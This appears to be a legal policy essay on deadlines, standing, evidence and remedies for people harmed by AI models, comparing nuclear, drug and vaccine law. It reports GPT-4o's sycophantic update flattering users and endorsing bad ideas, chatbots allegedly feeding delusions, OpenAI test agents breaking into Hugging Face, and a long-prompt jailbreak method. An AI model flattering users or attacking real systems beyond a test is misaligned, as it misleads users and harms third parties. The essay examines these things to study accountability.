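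Deciding what a person should have known is difficult after a suicide. In *Norgart v. Upjohn* (1999), a couple sued the maker of a sleeping drug six years after their daughter killed herself with an overdose. The California Supreme Court ruled that they sued too late because they had suspected soon after her death that somebody had wronged her. In *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005), the same court was more generous to a patient who had blamed her surgeon before learning that a surgical stapler might have failed. It held that suspecting the surgeon did not mean she should also have suspected the stapler. Parents who at first blame a school or a doctor could rely on *Fox* if they only later find their child's conversations with a chatbot.

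Some injuries get worse over many years. Under the federal law on compensation for dock workers, the time limit starts when the worker knows, or should know, that the injury is connected to the job, according to the Department of Labor's *Judges' Benchbook*. The *Benchbook* cites a worker who knew of his hearing loss in 1980. That earlier knowledge did not count against his claim for the further loss that a test revealed in 1986.

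The federal programme for vaccine injuries is stricter. A claimant has 36 months from the first symptom to file, under the rule quoted in the Supreme Court's *Sebelius v. Cloer* (2013), as reproduced by FindLaw. Melissa Cloer had her first symptoms in 1997, was diagnosed with multiple sclerosis in 2003 and learned in 2004 of a possible link to her hepatitis B vaccine. She filed her claim in 2005, about five years after the deadline.

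An outer time limit can bar a claim even when the claimant had no way of knowing about the harm. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), North Carolina residents had learned in 2009 that their well water was contaminated, and they blamed a company that had sold the land in 1987. State law barred claims more than ten years after the defendant's last act, so the deadline had passed 12 years before they learned of the contamination. The Supreme Court held that a federal discovery rule for pollution cases did not remove this outer limit.

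Deadlines for suing over a product vary by jurisdiction. In Texas, a claimant generally has to sue within 15 years of the sale. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives people three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or 25 years if a personal injury appeared too slowly for the person to sue within ten. A substantial modification of the product restarts the ten-year period.

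### Compensation after a nuclear accident

Radiation can cause a cancer that doctors find decades later. *Pub. Law 89-645*, a 1966 amendment to the U.S. Price-Anderson Act, dealt with this by letting the government require nuclear companies to give up certain defences in court. These companies could not use a state's time limit as a defence if the victim sued within three years of when they knew, or could reasonably have known, of the injury and its cause. The amendment also set an outer limit of ten years from the accident, which Congress has since removed.

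The waiver covers only an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The NRC's *Part 140—Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* says the waiver is meant to provide additional assurance of prompt compensation. The NRC decides whether an accident qualifies, and in 1980 it decided that the Three Mile Island accident did not. Residents who brought claims over that accident therefore could not use the waiver to avoid shorter state deadlines.

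International law has also moved towards longer time limits for claims. The Vienna Convention of 1963 on liability for nuclear damage set a general limit of ten years from the accident. The revised convention of 1997 allows 30 years for death and personal injury, as does a 2004 protocol to the similar Paris Convention, according to *Problems and Gaps in the Nuclear Liability Conventions* (2006). A girl exposed to radiation at the age of 10 who develops thyroid cancer at 30 would be too late to claim under the old limit but not under the new one. National law can also require victims to sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage and who was liable for it.

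The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees the convention, describes these limits as a compromise. Legal experts explain in its *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* that insurers do not want to hold reserves for decades against claims of unknown size, but that leaving late victims with nothing would be unreasonable. Proving or disproving that the accident caused an illness also becomes harder with time. The convention also lets states cap total compensation, which makes a long time limit easier to insure. The cap must be at least 300 million special drawing rights (a unit of account of the International Monetary Fund), which was about $411 million in May 2020.

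The nuclear rules allow much more time to claim compensation than to challenge a licence in court. Awarding compensation to a victim after 20 years does not cancel the permission on which the plant's owner relied. Reliance is therefore a poor reason to give people injured by AI models only a short time to seek damages.

Harm from a chatbot may be easier to prove than harm from radiation, because a conversation leaves a record. But OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. A long deadline would do little to help a family if the conversations no longer existed.

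### The case of Adam Raine

The dates in the suit by Adam Raine's parents show how much depends on when a deadline starts to run. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. OpenAI denies that its product caused his death, but that dispute does not change the dates.

| Date | Event | Days after release |
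|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | 0 |
| 12 July 2024 | A 60-day limit from release would end | 60 |
| September 2024 | Adam Raine starts using ChatGPT | 111 to 140 |
| 11 April 2025 | He dies | 333 |
| 13 May 2025 | A one-year limit from release would end | 365 |
| 26 August 2025 | His parents sue OpenAI | 470 |

A 60-day limit from release would have ended 273 days before his death and before he had started using ChatGPT, so nobody in the family could have met it. A one-year limit would have left his parents 32 days after his death to find out what had happened, hire a lawyer and file.

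A rule like the Clean Air Act's, which allows 60 days from when new grounds arise, would have helped the parents only if that period had started well after their son's death. If the death was the new ground, the period ended on 10 June 2025, and they sued 77 days after that. They might have been in time if the ground was what they learned from his conversations. California's ordinary two-year limit gave them until April 2027, even without a discovery rule.

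### An illustration of what each limit would catch

Nobody has published a measured distribution of the delay between an AI release and the discovery of harm, so the numbers here are illustrative. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 300 days, undiscovered harm has the same chance of being discovered each day. The share discovered within *t* days of release is 1 − e^(−*t*/300).

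For 60 days the formula gives 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. For one year it gives 70%. Under a discovery rule capped at three years from release, 97% of the harms would come to light in time. The results change considerably with the assumed mean:

| Mean delay | 60 days from release | One year from release | Discovery rule, capped at three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 86% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
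| 300 days | 18% | 70% | 97% |
| 1,500 days | 4% | 22% | 52% |

These figures assume that a victim can file on the day of discovery. If preparing a case takes 60 days, no victim can meet the 60-day limit. With a mean delay of 300 days, 64% of victims can then file within the one-year limit, and 97% can still file under the capped discovery rule.

If half the harms have a mean delay of 30 days and half have a mean delay of 1,500 days, a 60-day limit catches about 45% of all harms but misses nearly all the slow ones. An agency that looked only at the total might think the limit worked tolerably well.

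### Sorting AI harms by their delay

AI harms can be late for different reasons, and a limit that deals with one kind of delay may do nothing about another.

| Kind of harm | What comes late | Limit that would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden misuse | The attack | Time running from the injury |
| Slow psychological harm | The injury and the recognition of it | Discovery rule |
| Capability or weakness found later | The evidence, possibly before anyone is hurt | Later-grounds rule, or no deadline |
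| Effect of an update | The cause of the harm | Time running from the update |

Victims of sudden misuse usually learn of the harm quickly, but the misuse can happen at any time after release. Officials heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. A criminal could use such a weakness to shut down a hospital's computers 5 days after release, or 500. A 60-day limit running from release would cover only the earlier attack, while a limit running from the injury would cover both. A discovery rule would add little unless the intruder had stayed hidden in the hospital's systems.

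Slow psychological harm may have no clear starting date. Stein-Erik Soelberg, whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly fed for weeks, died about 15 months after GPT-4o's release, and his estate sued about four months later, according to Legal Newsline. A person who survives such an episode may be the last to recognise it, so a filing deadline that ran from the first symptom, as in the vaccine programme, would be especially harsh.

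Effects on a whole population can take even longer to recognise. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's launch. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), many of their allegations resemble claims that the social-media company Meta settled with states in August.

A capability or weakness that researchers find after a model's release may not have hurt anyone yet. In April 2024 Anthropic announced that a long prompt full of invented conversations could make several companies' models ignore their restrictions, including its own Claude 2, which it had released 266 days earlier. Time limits that run from an injury or its discovery are irrelevant to such a finding, because there has been no injury. A later-grounds rule or a petition without a deadline would let somebody act on the finding before an attack.

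Harm can come from an update made after the original release. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. A 60-day limit running from the model's release would have ended more than nine months before the update. But if every update restarted the time limit for challenging the whole model, a developer that made weekly updates could always face challenges to its original decision.

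The EU's product-liability rule avoids this by restarting the outer limit only after a substantial modification. Courts will have to decide which changes to an AI model are substantial, and a small change to its instructions can alter its behaviour more than a large change to its code. A person harmed by an unannounced update may also be unable to tell when the time limit restarted.

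## What a challenger must show and what can be ordered

A challenger who files in time must still show a federal court that they have standing, that the release caused the injury and that a court order would help. All three are harder to show when harm appears late, because the developer has often changed or replaced the model by the time a judge hears the case.

### Doctors who could not challenge a drug

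When the FDA approved the abortion drug mifepristone in 2000, it imposed restrictions that it later relaxed. In 2016 it allowed use up to ten weeks of pregnancy instead of seven and cut the required visits to a doctor from three to one. In 2021 it stopped enforcing the requirement for that one visit. Several doctors and four medical associations that oppose abortion sued in 2022. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that none of them had standing.

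The doctors neither prescribed nor used mifepristone. They argued that looser rules would cause more complications and bring more patients to emergency rooms, where doctors might have to complete abortions against their consciences. The Court agreed that being forced to do this would be a real injury, but federal law lets doctors refuse, and the challengers could not name one who had been made to take part. The doctors also argued that they would have less time for other patients. The Court found this too remote, since the same argument would let an emergency doctor sue over a higher speed limit because it would bring in more crash victims.

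The associations pointed to the money they had spent on studies and petitions about the drug. The Court answered that an organisation cannot create its own injury by spending money to oppose a policy. It also rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue, because it was willing to leave some disputes to the political process.

Suppose Congress created an agency to license AI models, and the agency approved one that gives dangerous advice about medicines. A patient poisoned by following the advice would have an injury that a court would recognize, but a doctor who treated 40 such patients would not. The Midas Project could not sue either, however much it spent documenting the cases. A hospital would have an injury if criminals used the model to shut down its computers. But because it would be challenging the agency's treatment of the developer, it would also have to show that such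 attacks were a predictable result of the approval. Records of earlier attacks that used similar models would help.

To seek an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) against the model in federal court, the Supreme Court requires a claimant to show a sufficient likelihood of future injury, not just a past one. Parents whose son died can claim damages, but a federal judge may ask how the model could still harm them, and a survivor who has stopped using it faces the same question. The people with the best proof of harm may therefore be poorly placed to ask for withdrawal. State courts set their own rules on standing, so this requirement does not bind the San Francisco court hearing the Raine case.

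### Who counts as a party

Standing would not be enough if Congress copied the wording that governs challenges to NRC licences. In 2018 Interim Storage Partners applied to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. Fasken, a business that grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells in the region, asked to intervene, meaning to join the licensing proceeding. The NRC refused because it thought Fasken had not raised a genuine dispute about a relevant fact or point of law. Texas sent comments but never asked to intervene. The NRC granted a 40-year licence in 2021, and a federal appeals court cancelled it two years later.

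The Supreme Court, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), reversed that judgment by six votes to three without deciding whether the licence was lawful. The Hobbs Act lets a "party aggrieved" challenge the NRC's final order, whereas the Administrative Procedure Act uses the broader term "person". Only the applicant and those the NRC has admitted to the proceeding are parties. Commenting does not make someone a party, and the Court compared it to sending a brief to a court as an outsider. Fasken could challenge the NRC's refusal to admit it, but it had already done so and lost. The three dissenters thought the NRC should have admitted Fasken.

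The rule is reasonable for Texas, which knew about the project and could have asked to join. It would be harsh on someone injured by a licensed AI model three years after its release. During the licensing proceeding she had not been injured and perhaps had never heard of the model. If the law allowed only a "party" to bring a challenge, she could not sue even if Congress abolished the 60-day deadline. If the law said "person" instead, she could try, provided she had standing.

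People near a reactor can usually tell in advance that a licence may affect them. Righetti and colleagues explain that in many reactor cases the NRC presumes that anyone who lives or spends much time within about 50 miles has standing, because a release of radioactive material could reach them. Distance can't identify the people a chatbot may harm. An agency could treat every likely user as affected, which might give it millions of possible parties, or it could wait until people are hurt, by which time the proceeding has ended.

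### What the documents can prove

A system card can prove what a developer tested and what it knew on a given date. OpenAI published Astra's jailbreak results, for example, so it cannot plausibly claim that it thought the safeguards were perfect. But the card does not show what Astra told a particular user. An outside evaluation is more independent, although the evaluators may have tested a version earlier than the one that caused the harm.

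Incident reports are most useful for showing that the developer had been warned, so ten reports of similar harm from before the claimant's injury would help more than a hundred from after it.

Internal records can be even better evidence. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and that he had used it to harass her. She also alleges in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that OpenAI's safety system deactivated his account and that staff restored it. If she can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it had no reason to worry about him. Her claims include negligent entrustment, which means carelessly giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it.

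Claimants can demand such records before trial, but developers can object that they contain trade secrets. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a California appeals court held that people suing over a failed tyre had not shown enough need for the company's secret rubber formula. Someone who wanted a model's training data would have to explain why test results or chat logs would not be enough. Judges often allow access on condition that only the lawyers and their experts see the material. This protects the developer's secrets, but the next victim may have to argue for access to the same documents.

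Incident reports filed with California are secret, but that alone does not entitle a developer to withhold its own copy in a lawsuit. The secrecy still matters earlier, when a victim has to decide whether there is a case. Kierans and colleagues argue that secrecy about safety work makes it hard to check developers' claims and to establish liability.

### Showing what caused the harm

Negligence and wrongful-death claims over chatbots will probably depend on whether claimants can prove causation, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. Claimants have little case law to guide them. Mondaq notes that courts have not adopted a general theory of what developers owe users or what makes a chatbot defective.

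The developer may blame the user, as OpenAI does when it says Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. Stocktwits reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that his family's side replies that OpenAI twice changed its Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. If that is true, some of what ChatGPT said resulted from OpenAI's own policy. Under California law, misuse is generally a complete defence only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a company that writes rules for conversations about suicide has foreseen that users will start them.

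If a criminal used the model, the claimant can draw an analogy with nuclear law, under which operators remain liable for harm that others cause if the operators' security was inadequate. Kierans and colleagues would apply the same principle to AI developers. The developer could answer that the criminal would have got the same help from a competitor's model. A court might be reluctant to accept this, because several careless developers could then each escape liability by pointing to the others' models.

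Statistics may not be enough to prove that a chatbot caused a particular case of an illness that also occurs without AI. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people who do not use a chatbot have a delusional episode each year, compared with 15 in every 100,000 similar people who do. The chatbot then accounts for 5 of the 15 cases among users, or a third. A civil claimant normally has to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the episode, so these statistics alone would not be enough. If the rate among users were 25 in every 100,000, the chatbot would account for 15 of the 25 cases, or 60%, and the statistics alone might be enough.

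The lower figure could still justify restricting the model. With ten million users, five extra cases per 100,000 would mean 500 extra episodes a year. An agency could act on that total even though no individual could prove that the chatbot had caused their episode. Either way, experts would have to rule out the possibility that the extra cases appear only because people already at risk use chatbots more.

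The claimant must also identify which version of the model caused the harm. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Adam Raine died two weeks before the update of 25 April 2025 that made the model more flattering, so that update cannot have caused his death.

One way to tell whether the original release or a later update contributed to a harm is to rerun the conversation on both versions. Suppose experts run a fatal exchange about drugs 200 times on each, and the original version gives a dangerous dose 4 times and the updated version 60 times. The update then looks like the main cause, and a challenge to the original release would be weak. If the original had given the dose 58 times, the danger would have been present at release.

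Such a test works only if the developer has kept both versions. The experts would also need the user's earlier chats and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. OpenAI found that stored memories of a user sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree), so a test in a new account could miss the behaviour that hurt the user.

Even a clear result may not show that the model should have been withheld. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes courts as asking whether a particular feature works like a traditional product component or safety mechanism. This helps claimants, who need not prove that all software is a product, but it focuses the case on individual safeguards. To challenge the release itself, a claimant would have to show that no safeguard available at the time would have made the model acceptably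 safe.

### Judging the decision by what people knew then or know now

When harm appears late, the result of a review often depends on whether the decision is judged by what was known at release or by what was learned later. If researchers find a dangerous ability that nobody could reasonably have found before release, the model is dangerous even though the developer was not careless.

| Procedure | Knowledge that counts | Likely result for such a danger |
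|---|---|---|
| Court review of an agency's approval | What the agency had before it | Challenger loses |
| Negligence claim | What a careful developer knew or should have found out | Claimant loses |
| Failure-to-warn claim in California | What was known or knowable when the product was supplied | Claimant loses |
| Design-defect claim in California | Can include what came to light later | Claimant may win |
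| Request for a regulator to act now | What people know now | Regulator may act |

Courts have a practical reason to judge an agency's decision on the record it had at the time. In *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), a case about nuclear licensing, the Supreme Court repeated an earlier warning that agencies could never finish a case if every new fact entitled someone to a rehearing. An approval can therefore remain lawful even after the model is known to be dangerous.

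California's design-defect rule is much better for claimants. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's highest court let juries use hindsight to decide whether a design carried excessive preventable danger. Once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), claimants in the suits over GPT-4o argue that its risks outweighed its benefits when safer designs were feasible, and that OpenAI failed to warn of dangers it knew or could have known at release. They could win the design claim even if they lose the warning claim.

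Hindsight can also make a sensible decision look careless. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those deciding beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those told that the flood had happened thought the city negligent for not paying. Asking them to correct for hindsight made no significant difference.

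The same effect could hurt a developer. Suppose it reasonably estimates a 1% chance that a release will cause $500 million in damage, and expects $50 million in benefits. The expected damage is $5 million, so the release is worthwhile. If the damage happens, a jury may compare $500 million with $50 million and conclude that the decision was reckless.

Judging developers only by what they knew rewards them for not looking for risks. Under negligence law, courts reduce this problem by asking what a careful company would have found. OpenAI's April 2025 update is a good test case for this standard. Its general evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, even though it had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec discouraged such behaviour. Some expert testers also thought the model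 felt "slightly off". OpenAI later said that launching the update was "the wrong call".

That admission does not prove negligence, because OpenAI made it in hindsight. The missing test is better evidence of negligence, because OpenAI knew enough to create one before the launch. OpenAI's decision to withdraw the update would be less useful in federal court, where Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars claimants from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect. The rule is meant to keep companies from avoiding repairs for fear of liability.

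It is fairer to blame or punish a developer based on what was known on release day, but that is a poor basis for deciding whether the model should stay available. If the $500 million loss would now recur every year, withdrawal could be necessary even if the original release was right. A court or agency that makes both decisions using the same knowledge may punish a developer that acted reasonably or leave a dangerous model in use.

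### What a court or agency can order

The April 2025 update also shows how quickly a developer can repair a hosted model. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It monitored use over the weekend, and late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, taking about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April, and Sam Altman said paying users would follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

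OpenAI restored the earlier version of its model without being ordered to. It still had that version, controlled the computers and agreed that something was wrong. A judge could require a similar reversal but would first need evidence, which the developer might dispute for months. An earlier version may also have faults. The one OpenAI restored was still GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine's parents blame for his death.

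An order to add a safeguard leaves more of the service intact than an order to withdraw the model, but a federal injunction must state in reasonable detail what the company has to do. An order to "make ChatGPT safe" would be too vague. An order to end any conversation in which a user describes a plan for suicide would be clearer, although experts would still have to agree on how to measure compliance.

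A court can also order a developer to block one user without affecting anyone else's access. In her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), Jane Doe asked a San Francisco judge to bar her former boyfriend from ChatGPT and make OpenAI ensure he had not opened new accounts. On 13 April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's existing account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

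The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) objects that the man whose access was cut off was not a party to the case, so he could not defend his right to free speech. It asks whether a court could cut someone off from Gmail in the same way. This is a serious objection, and a court could address it by letting the user take part before it made a longer order.

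Withdrawal is the most drastic order, as the suspension of Anthropic's models showed, and it also takes the model away from people it helps. If an agency had licensed the model, a court that found the licence unlawful might still leave it in force while the agency reconsidered. The appeals court in Washington set out the usual test in *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), a dispute over Nuclear Regulatory Commission fees. Judges weigh how serious the agency's error was against how much disruption cancelling its decision would cause. A developer with millions of customers would rely heavily on the disruption to argue for keeping the licence in force.

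With an open-weight model, most of these orders would achieve very little.

| Order | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Add a safeguard | Can protect all users once installed | Reaches only new copies, and users may be able to remove it |
| Shut out a user | Developer can close the account | There is no account to close |
| Return to an earlier version | Possible within about a day if the developer kept it | Users choose which version to run |
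| Withdraw the model | Can end all access | Stops official downloads but not existing copies |
| Pay damages | Possible | Possible, and often the main remedy left |

A federal injunction, like an order under the FRONTIER Act, would not bind someone who downloaded the model last year and runs it independently of the developer. A developer could argue that a claimant lacks standing to seek withdrawal, because an order that leaves 50,000 copies running would not relieve the threat. The claimant could reply that fewer new downloads would reduce the risk somewhat, which might be enough for standing even though it would not make the existing copies safer.

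### Orders while the case is pending

Interim relief protects a claimant until the court decides the case. A temporary restraining order is the quickest kind, while a preliminary injunction can last until judgment. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction to show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships is in their favour, and that the order would serve the public interest.

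These requirements favour narrow requests. In December 2025 a federal judge extended by 45 days an order that stopped OpenAI from using the name "Cameo" for a feature of its video generator Sora, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporary Ban on ‘Cameo’ Branding Extended in IP Suit* (2025). A company called Cameo had sued over its trademark. OpenAI could comply by renaming the feature, without changing the model. Someone who asks a judge to suspend a whole model must show, before either side has presented all its evidence, that the danger outweighs the loss to everyone who uses it.

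The mifepristone case shows the risk of ordering a product withdrawn before a challenge has been fully decided. In April 2023 a district judge in Texas in effect ordered the drug off the market, 23 years after its approval. Five days later an appeals court restored the original approval but not the later, looser rules on its use. The Supreme Court then suspended the judge's entire order, and mifepristone remained available. In June 2024 the justices ruled that the challengers had no standing. If the judge's order had taken effect, patients would have lost the drug because of a case that should have failed at the start.

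Money is another obstacle, because federal judges normally require a claimant who obtains interim relief to provide security for the defendant's losses in case the order proves wrong. If suspending a model cost its developer $10 million a day, a 90-day suspension would cost $900 million. Judges can set a much lower sum, and sometimes do in cases brought in the public interest, but a family could not count on that.

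### When the developer replaces the model

A federal case becomes moot when a ruling can no longer make a practical difference to the parties. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than six months after Adam Raine's parents sued, so an order to remove it would now have no effect. Their claim for damages survives because retiring the model does not compensate them for his death.

If replacing a model always ended the case, a developer could avoid every order by updating often enough. Courts guard against this. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a defendant who voluntarily stops wrongful behaviour must show that it could not reasonably be expected to recur. In a 1993 case, Jacksonville, Florida, had replaced a disputed programme for awarding city contracts with a similar one. The Court let the challengers continue because the new programme disadvantaged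 them in the same basic way.

A claimant could make the same argument about a successor model by testing it. If the new model gives the same dangerous answers, the developer is continuing the same conduct under a new model name. If it reliably refuses to give them, the request for an injunction should probably fail, because the claimant already has what the court could have ordered.

A request is less likely to become pointless before judgment if claimants aim it at a behaviour rather than a named model. An order to withdraw GPT-4o would have lost its purpose when OpenAI retired the model. The families who want ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm are asking for a change OpenAI could still make, whichever model ChatGPT uses by the time of judgment.

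## Designing a review procedure for AI releases

A law written for AI releases could remove many of the obstacles that challengers face under older statutes. Its drafters would have to decide what triggers a review, who conducts it, who can request one, the deadline for a decision and whether a refusal can be challenged in court. Congress would have to settle the main points itself. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that licensing AI models is such a question.

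### What starts a review

Release is the most convenient trigger for a review, because it happens on a known date and the developer has just finished its tests. But a review tied to release misses harm from models that only the developer can use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test that prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks, according to Broadband Breakfast. OpenAI had never released one of the two models involved, so nobody could have challenged its release. A review of the other model's release would have examined what customers could do with it, and probably not how OpenAI ran its own tests.

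Making internal use trigger a review would close this gap, but developers run experiments constantly and no agency could review each one. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a licensing system for AI modelled on aircraft certification, lists unauthorised deployment, including inside the company, among the five main obstacles to such a system. Salvador would therefore involve the regulator before training starts. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would need permission to train the model, and would have to estimate how its capabilities would develop. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on the requirements the model must meet before release and which experiments would show that it meets them.

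A lighter rule could require a review when a developer first lets staff across the company use a powerful model, or first gives the model access to the internet. OpenAI already tests its models before giving staff this access. The rule would not cover an agent that escapes from a closed test, so the law would also need to require a review after an incident.

An incident trigger works for both released and unreleased models, but only after something has gone wrong. Its wording determines which incidents count. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that two members of Congress cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, yet their bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. A drafter could instead exclude only harm that stays inside the test. An attack on a real company would then count even if it began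 during testing, but a simulated attack on an imaginary bank would not.

Updates are harder to define. According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a report before deploying a new or "substantially modified" model. The forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists defining "substantially modified" as one of the new office's many tasks. Writing the definition could take longer than some models stay on sale. Mark and Scher explain that the White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can then take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take up to 240 days in total, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer the comments.

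Congress could exempt the agency from White House review, as Mark and Scher recommend, or put a basic definition of a substantial update in the statute. An update might count as substantial if it lets the model take new kinds of action, opens it to a new group such as children, or removes a safeguard that the developer's safety report relied on. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users would not meet this definition because it changed only how the model talked, but incident reports might have caught it.

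### Who conducts it

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares two options for who could vet models before release. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already tests models developers submit voluntarily. The other is a government-licensed private firm, like the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act.

CAISI could use classified information more easily than a private verifier, and everyone would know who was responsible. But its budget is $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. It also answers to the president, so a White House could use it to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. A private verifier is more independent of the White House but depends on fees from the companies it examines. Sexton points out that under the FRONTIER Act neither the verifiers nor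 the government would have to decide before a launch whether to block the model.

A review after release also needs to separate the people who approved a model from those who judge challenges to it. The NRC does not do this for petitions, which its staff judge. CAISI could make the original decision, and a separate board of lawyers and engineers, similar to the NRC's licensing boards, could hear challenges to it. The board would have to compete with CAISI and developers for scarce AI specialists.

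Formal independence may not last, either. In a report for the AI Now Institute, the engineers Guerra and Khlaaf describe how policymakers have reduced the independence of nuclear regulators to speed up power supplies for AI. Anthropic proposes having a federal judge decide on suspensions, and a judge would be better protected against such pressure. But judges lack technical staff, so they would still rely heavily on the department's evidence and the developer's reply.

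### Who can ask, and how soon they get an answer

Anyone can petition the NRC, and there are good reasons to copy this. Allowing only injured people to petition could exclude a researcher who finds a dangerous capability or an employee who knows that a test was skipped. But a popular model has far more users than a reactor has neighbours. If a model had 500 million users and one in 100,000 filed a petition each year, the agency reviewing AI releases would receive 5,000 petitions a year. If each took 150 hours, roughly as long as some NRC staff reported that a single petition took them, the agency would need more than 400 full-time employees to answer them.

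The agency could reduce its work by answering petitions about the same behaviour together. The law could also let anyone submit evidence but reserve the right to a reasoned decision for people the model has injured, businesses that depend on it, employees with inside knowledge, and researchers who can reproduce the danger. This would deny that right to people who are merely worried, but to few people with useful evidence.

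If the agency has a deadline for its review, the procedure needs to say what happens when the agency misses it. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous ingredient of antifreeze, killed more than 100 people in the United States. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show the Food and Drug Administration that new drugs were safe, but a company could start selling a drug if the agency did not object within 60 days. Salvador notes that Congress extended this period to 180 days in 1962, after another drug, thalidomide, caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

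If an agency does not answer a petition about an AI model within a set time, the law should treat its silence as a refusal, which the petitioner could then challenge in court. Otherwise, the agency might avoid court review by never answering. A reasonable limit might be 30 days to decide whether to open a review and another 60 to complete it.

### Letting a court examine a refusal

Congress can override the presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney* that an agency's refusal to act cannot be challenged in court. To do so, a statute would have to specify when the agency "shall" open a review and let anyone injured by a refusal to open one sue, whether or not they took part in an earlier proceeding.

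The Toxic Substances Control Act already has a similar review procedure. Anyone can petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate a chemical. The EPA has 90 days to answer, and if it refuses or doesn't respond, the petitioner has 60 days to sue. In many of these cases, the judge considers the evidence afresh. In November 2016, a group of organisations petitioned the EPA about fluoride in drinking water, and the EPA refused in early 2017. In September 2024, a federal judge in California found that the fluoride posed an unreasonable risk to children's intelligence and ordered the EPA to respond with regulatory action, and the EPA appealed.

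The fluoride case shows that an outsider can overturn an agency's refusal in court, but the judgment took almost eight years, whereas OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT after 21 months. For AI models, Congress could have the court decide only whether the agency dealt properly with the petitioner's evidence, and require a ruling based on written documents within 30 days. Any such right to challenge a refusal could lead judges to set the agency's priorities, but that risk is smaller if the court can only order the agency to reconsider and give better reasons.

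Congress is moving the other way in environmental law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), the House passed a bill on infrastructure permits on 1 December that the Senate had already approved. The bill limits many court challenges to 150 days and makes it harder for the government to revoke permits. AI developers could ask for the same protection, although they don't have to recover their costs over several decades, as pipeline companies do.

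### One model under three designs

Suppose a licensed, hosted model that answers questions about medicines goes on sale on day 0. It first injures someone on day 120. On day 200, doctors show that it has repeatedly caused the same injury, and on day 300 the developer replaces it. The outcome depends on the kind of deadline the law sets.

| Design | When a challenge is possible | What happens | With incident reports |
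|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day fixed deadline | Until day 60 | The time runs out 60 days before the first injury | No change |
| 60-day later-grounds rule | Until day 260 | At least 40 days remain for a ruling | Until day 235, with at least 65 days for a ruling |
| Approval renewed every 180 days | At the renewals on days 180 and 360 | The agency renews 20 days before the pattern is known | The agency may know of three injuries by day 175 |

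A longer fixed deadline would not help much. The permitting bill's 150-day deadline would expire 30 days after the first injury, when nobody could yet tell whether that injury was an isolated case.

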